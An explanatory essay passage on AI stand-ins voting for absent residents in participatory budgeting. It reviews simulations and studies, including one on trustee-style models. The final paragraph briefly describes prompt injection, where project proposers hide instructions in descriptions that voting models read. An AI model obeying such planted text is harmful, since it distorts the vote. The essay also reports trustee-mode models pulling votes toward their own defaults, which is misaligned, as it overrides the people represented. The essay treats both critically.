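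The researchers instead gave each person a stand-in fitted to her past ballots. If the vector x describes an option's features, such as cost and impact, the stand-in estimates how much weight w she gives each feature and how high her threshold for approval is, t. The estimated probability that she approves the option is

P(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x − t)))

and the stand-in approves every option for which w·x is at least t.

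Each of the 100 simulations had 20 voters, 14 in a majority group and six in a minority, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. When some voters were absent, voters went more rounds in a row without getting anything they approved of. When AI stand-ins voted for the absent, fairness stayed relatively stable until voters were missing more than half the rounds. Beyond that point, the stand-ins had too few ballots to learn from.

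The test suited the method because the simulated voters made their choices by nearly the same formula that the stand-ins fitted, their tastes never changed, and both groups were equally likely to be absent. The most serious limitation is that people who have never voted, whom a city would most want to reach, have no record from which to build a stand-in.

In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral thesis from Toulouse, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) studies "digital twins", AI agents meant to represent individual citizens. The data came from an online experiment during Brazil's 2022 election, in which 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policy proposals. He trained language models on half the volunteers and had them predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, education and political leaning. The best of six models was right 76.7% of the time,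 and three others about 70% of the time. In most comparisons, the models were more accurate than the assumption that people always prefer their own side's proposals. All six predicted liberals' choices better than conservatives', and college graduates' choices better than those of people without a degree.

The models were better at estimating what the whole group wanted. The choices of a random 5% of the volunteers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how popular the proposals were with all 267. Adding predicted choices for a fifth of the remaining volunteers raised that to about 75%. With a random 25% of the volunteers, adding predictions gained only seven to ten percentage points. But these samples were drawn at random from people who had all chosen to take part. The residents who turn up for a budget vote are not a random sample of the town, and the experiment does not show that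 predictions can correct for the difference.

### Voting in someone's long-term interest

Even if an AI could predict perfectly how an absent citizen would vote, it would still be an open question whether it should vote that way. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who use their own judgement about what is good for their constituents. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches using four language models and 100 invented American voters.

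For the first role, the models predicted how each person would vote. For the second, they scored how a yes or a no would affect her in the short and the long term. In one version, the researchers combined the scores as

U = α · short-term score + (1 − α) · long-term score

and cast the vote with the higher total. They also recorded each model's default answer, the one it gave without any voter profile.

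On contested policies such as immigration and the minimum wage, giving more weight to the long term moved the votes towards the model's default. With GPT-4o, agreement with the default rose from 63% to 83%. Across the models, agreement rose from 19% to nearly 62% for Republican profiles but fell from 92% to 86% for Democratic ones. It rose from 54% to 76% for profiles earning under $50,000 and from 73% to 78% for those earning over $100,000.

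The argument for trustees is that people can misjudge their own interests. On five subjects where experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation, Republican profiles' agreement with the expert view rose from 68% to 87%. The models' defaults also matched the expert view on these subjects, so the same pull towards the default looked like better judgement. Most choices in a budget vote are contested, since experts cannot tell a resident whether she should prefer a playground to a bus shelter. A trustee stand-in would probably move many such votes towards the defaults of one company's model, and move some groups' votes further than others'.

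### Restoring numbers without restoring views

Stand-ins for absent voters can give a group its full number of ballots. Under Equal Shares, this also restores the group's share of the money, which helps if its members want similar things. In the ten-voter town where two of the four Southerners stayed home, two stand-ins that copied their neighbours' votes would get the South's project funded again.

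Doubling the money given to the two Southerners who voted would have had the same effect without AI. A stand-in built from a profile often amounts to reweighting, because the model infers what absent people want from similar people who took part, so it fails in the same circumstances. In the town of 1,000 where weighting picked the wrong allocation rule, stand-ins trained on the 60 members of group Y who gave feedback would make the same mistake. They would cast all 540 silent members' votes for B, although half of those members favoured A.

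A language model has also learned from a great deal of text by and about people who never vote on budgets, so its votes might reflect something about the silent members that the 60 ballots do not. This is the best reason to expect AI stand-ins to work better than weighting the ballots. But the exaggerated gap between men and women suggests that some of what the model learned is stereotype. To find out whether the extra information helps, researchers would need to ask nonvoters what they wanted and compare their answers with the results of both methods.

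### Consent, silence and responsibility

These simulations measure ballots and outcomes, so they cannot show whether citizens would accept being represented by AI. Fulay's voters were invented, and the Aarau residents had answered a survey about their city's budget. Pournaras discusses a Greek survey of 1,876 people in which 69.6% favoured electronic voting, but he reports no question about AI representatives. People who favour electronic voting may not want an AI to vote for them.

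The nearest example of consent is the food charity in Pittsburgh, where participants who completed the process chose the model that would vote for them. A city could similarly let residents ask for an AI stand-in, see its ballot before the count, and change or withdraw it. Pournaras describes AI representatives that give advice or make "(approved)" choices on a voter's behalf.

But requiring consent brings back participation bias, because people who ignore ballots and surveys are unlikely to sign up for a stand-in. If the city instead creates stand-ins for everyone who does not object, it will include these people but speak for them without permission. Shah and colleagues argue that absence does not mean consent to whatever the others decide, since people may be ill or face other barriers. For the same reason, failing to opt out should not count as consent to a predicted vote.

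Some people abstain on purpose. Pournaras accepts that abstention can send a powerful message, and Majumdar and colleagues say their proposal is not meant for deliberate abstainers. But a city would struggle to tell them from other non-voters. The Aarau simulation counted distrust of institutions as a barrier that a stand-in could overcome, but for some of the Chicago residents who expected nothing from the city, distrust was the reason for not voting. A ballot cast in their names would make their protest look like support. At the least, a council should publish how many people voted themselves, so that votes cast by stand-ins don't hide a low turnout.

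A resident who votes carelessly is responsible for the mistake, but if an AI misrepresents her, she could blame the company that built the model, the officials who supplied her profile, or the council that counted the ballot. Majumdar and colleagues ask who should choose the data and whether citizens will keep control of their representatives, but leave both questions open. The council should answer for the result, since it alone decides whether predicted ballots count. It would also have to let residents check the ballots predicted for them, which means keeping a record that links each person to a ballot and protecting that record from everyone else.

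Many stand-ins could also make the same mistake. Thousands may run on one model, so a software update could change many votes at once. Gudiño-Rosero also studies attacks that hide instructions in the text a model reads. In participatory budgeting, the people competing for the money write the project descriptions, so they could hide instructions there. A council could guard against some of this by counting the votes with and without stand-ins and publishing both results. If the winners differed, it would have to explain to residents who had voted why votes that no person cast should decide the result.
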